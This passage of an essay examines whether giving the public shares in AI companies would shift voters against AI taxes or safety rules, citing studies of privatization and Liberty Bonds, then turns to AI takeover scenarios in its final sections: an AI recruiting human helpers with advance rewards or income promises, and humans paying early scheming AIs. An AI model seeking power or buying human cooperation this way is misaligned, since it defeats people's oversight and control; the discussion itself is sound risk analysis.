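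### Selling shares to win voters

Politicians have long understood that owning shares may change how people vote. *Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002) models a right-wing government that sells state companies to win an election. Middle-class voters at first favour redistribution, so they lean left. If they buy enough shares, they come to oppose policies that would reduce the shares' value, so they vote for the right.

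The government has to set a low price to persuade them to buy that many shares. At that price, people want more shares than are available, so the government also limits how many each person can buy, which stops the rich from buying them all. In an earlier version, *Machiavellian Underpricing*, Biais and Perotti explain that the discount has to be larger in a more unequal country, because its middle class has more to gain from redistribution.

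Sometimes the government does best by giving the shares away. People may refuse to buy shares because they expect that others will refuse too, and that the left will then win and the shares will lose value. If enough people expect this, it happens. Free shares solve the problem because nobody has to decide whether to buy. The strategy can still fail if inequality is extreme, or if managers and other insiders demand so much that too little remains for voters.

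An AI company or a friendly government could use free shares in the same way. But a universal stake would not necessarily turn people against redistribution. Suppose every American held $20,600 through the Sanders fund, which would own half of the companies it covers. A tax of 10 percent on all the companies' shares would cost each person $2,060 through the fund. If the government divided the revenue equally, each person would get back about $4,120, because private owners would pay the other half of the tax. People who owned no other AI shares would therefore gain from the tax.

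If a safety rule and a tax lowered AI companies' value by the same amount, only the tax would raise money that could be paid to the public. A universal stake could therefore increase voters' opposition to limits on AI more than their opposition to taxes on it.

Evidence from other industries gives this worry some support. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (2015) examines mutual companies, owned by their customers, that converted and listed on the stock market. In the affected areas, the vote share of right-of-centre parties rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points. Similar conversions without a listing suggest that the extra wealth alone does not explain the rise.

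In *The Financialization of Policy Preferences*, Pagliari, Phillips and Young (2018) found in three datasets on Americans that people who owned financial assets were less supportive of stricter financial regulation. This is a correlation, and people who already disliked regulation may have been more likely to invest. Margalit and Shayo's experiment is better evidence because it randomly assigned who could trade.

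Ownership can also turn people against whoever is in charge when their investments lose money. During the First World War, the American government sold Liberty Bonds to ordinary households. The bonds lost value before the 1920 election, while a Democrat was president. In *Financial Asset Ownership and Political Partisanship*, Hilt and Rahn found that counties where more people owned these bonds turned against the Democrats in the presidential elections of 1920 and 1924. To separate the effect of the bonds from other differences between counties, they used the local severity of the 1918 influenza epidemic, which had disrupted the largest sales campaign.

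A government that gave everyone AI shares could face the same reaction if share prices collapsed. People might also blame whoever had just passed a safety law, even if the law had little to do with the fall.

### Loyalty to the law or to an AI company

The contents of the stake could matter as much as its size. Shares in a single AI company would give the public a reason to want that company to beat its rivals, and perhaps to forgive its leaders for breaking rules. If the public instead owned a fund that held half of every large AI company, it would have a clearer reason to oppose a chief executive's attempt to take control.

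The fund's owners would still gain from weaker rules for the whole AI industry. Investing in other industries as well would reduce this problem, because the owners would lose more if AI damaged the rest of the economy. But it would also make the fund worse insurance against AGI.

Employees have a far more concentrated stake than any citizen would under a universal scheme. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and he returned, and he was back within days. Many employees expected to sell some of their shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, so it is unclear how much the money mattered.

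That was a dispute inside a company, not a bid to control a country. But the board's job included restraining the chief executive, and most of the workers the company depended on took his side. An extra $1,030 a year would hardly have changed their financial interests.

Paying the staff of AI companies partly in a broad index fund might do more to change those interests. An engineer with $5 million in their employer's shares would lose a great deal by reporting misconduct that made the price collapse, but much less if the $5 million were in a fund covering the whole market. Companies would resist this, since they give employees shares to make them care about the company.

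Who pays the dividend also matters. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how governments can keep the loyalty of elites and the army by distributing wealth. A president who controlled the public fund and tried to stay in office illegally could continue the payments and warn that a successor might end them. The dividend would then give people a reason to support the takeover. An independent trust would help only as long as the president could not replace its managers.

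### When the bidder is an AI system

An AI system that wanted power for itself might also look for human supporters. The summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with the researcher Carl Shulman, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, lists ways an AI takeover could happen, including cyber attacks, robot armies, threats to use biological weapons, and offers of technology and other advantages to countries that cooperate.

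A government that received such an offer would face a decision much like the engineer's. It might want the technology, or fear what would happen if a rival accepted first. A national dividend in the United States would not deter the government of a country that received none of it. Sharing AI's gains internationally would give other governments something to lose, though perhaps too little to outweigh a military advantage.

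Human loyalty would matter only while the AI needed people's help. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that sufficiently capable AI systems could win a conflict against all of humanity. Such systems might not need human allies, and then a dividend could not protect people by changing how people behaved. But a weaker system might still need someone to rent a building, connect a computer or mix chemicals.

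Some of these helpers might not know who was paying them. A person who accepts an odd job from an anonymous online employer isn't weighing the chance that a takeover will succeed. A secure income could still help, because someone who didn't need the money could more easily turn down a suspicious job, even without understanding the danger. This is one of the clearer benefits of a high income floor.

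Other helpers would know they were dealing with an AI. It could offer them something a dividend can't buy, such as a new treatment for a dying child, and deliver it in advance so that they would not have to trust the AI to keep a promise.

Promises about the distant future would be less convincing. A helper could not sue an AI system that had overthrown the courts. The system might keep its small promises while people could still shut it down, and break the large ones later. If the engineer in the earlier example saw only a one in ten chance of receiving the reward after a successful takeover, the reward would be worth 10 instead of 100. Even with an 80 percent chance that the takeover succeeded, the engineer would refuse, because the expected gain would be 8 and the expected loss 14.

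Some AI systems might be more trustworthy than a human conspirator. If people could inspect a system and confirm that it would keep its word, its offers would be much more dangerous. Current methods for understanding AI systems are far from making that possible.

An AI could also copy the idea of broad ownership by promising everyone a large income if they did not resist. People would have less reason to accept if their government had already shared AI's gains by paying them a good dividend. With logarithmic utility, an extra $50,000 a year is worth about three times as much to someone with an income of $10,000 as to someone with an income of $60,000.

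Humans can also make offers to AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers paying systems that have bad aims but are too weak to take over, in exchange for help against more dangerous systems that come later. Such a system would doubt that people would pay, so people would have to offer it more, just as an untrustworthy AI would have to offer more to a human helper.

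How much they would have to offer an AI depends on its attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* explains that if extra resources are worth less and less to an AI, it may prefer a fairly small guaranteed payment to a risky attempt to take everything. The person with −1/c utility would reject a bid with an 80 percent chance of success for the same reason. An AI that valued every extra galaxy equally would be as hard to satisfy as the person with linear utility.

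AI systems might also gain power without asking anyone to join a bid for it. They could do valuable work, take over management jobs and advise governments, all within the law, while people lived comfortably on their dividends. Nobody would risk a penalty or lose their stake by going along. Each job an AI system took over would raise the companies' profits, so the public, as part owner, would be paid a little more.
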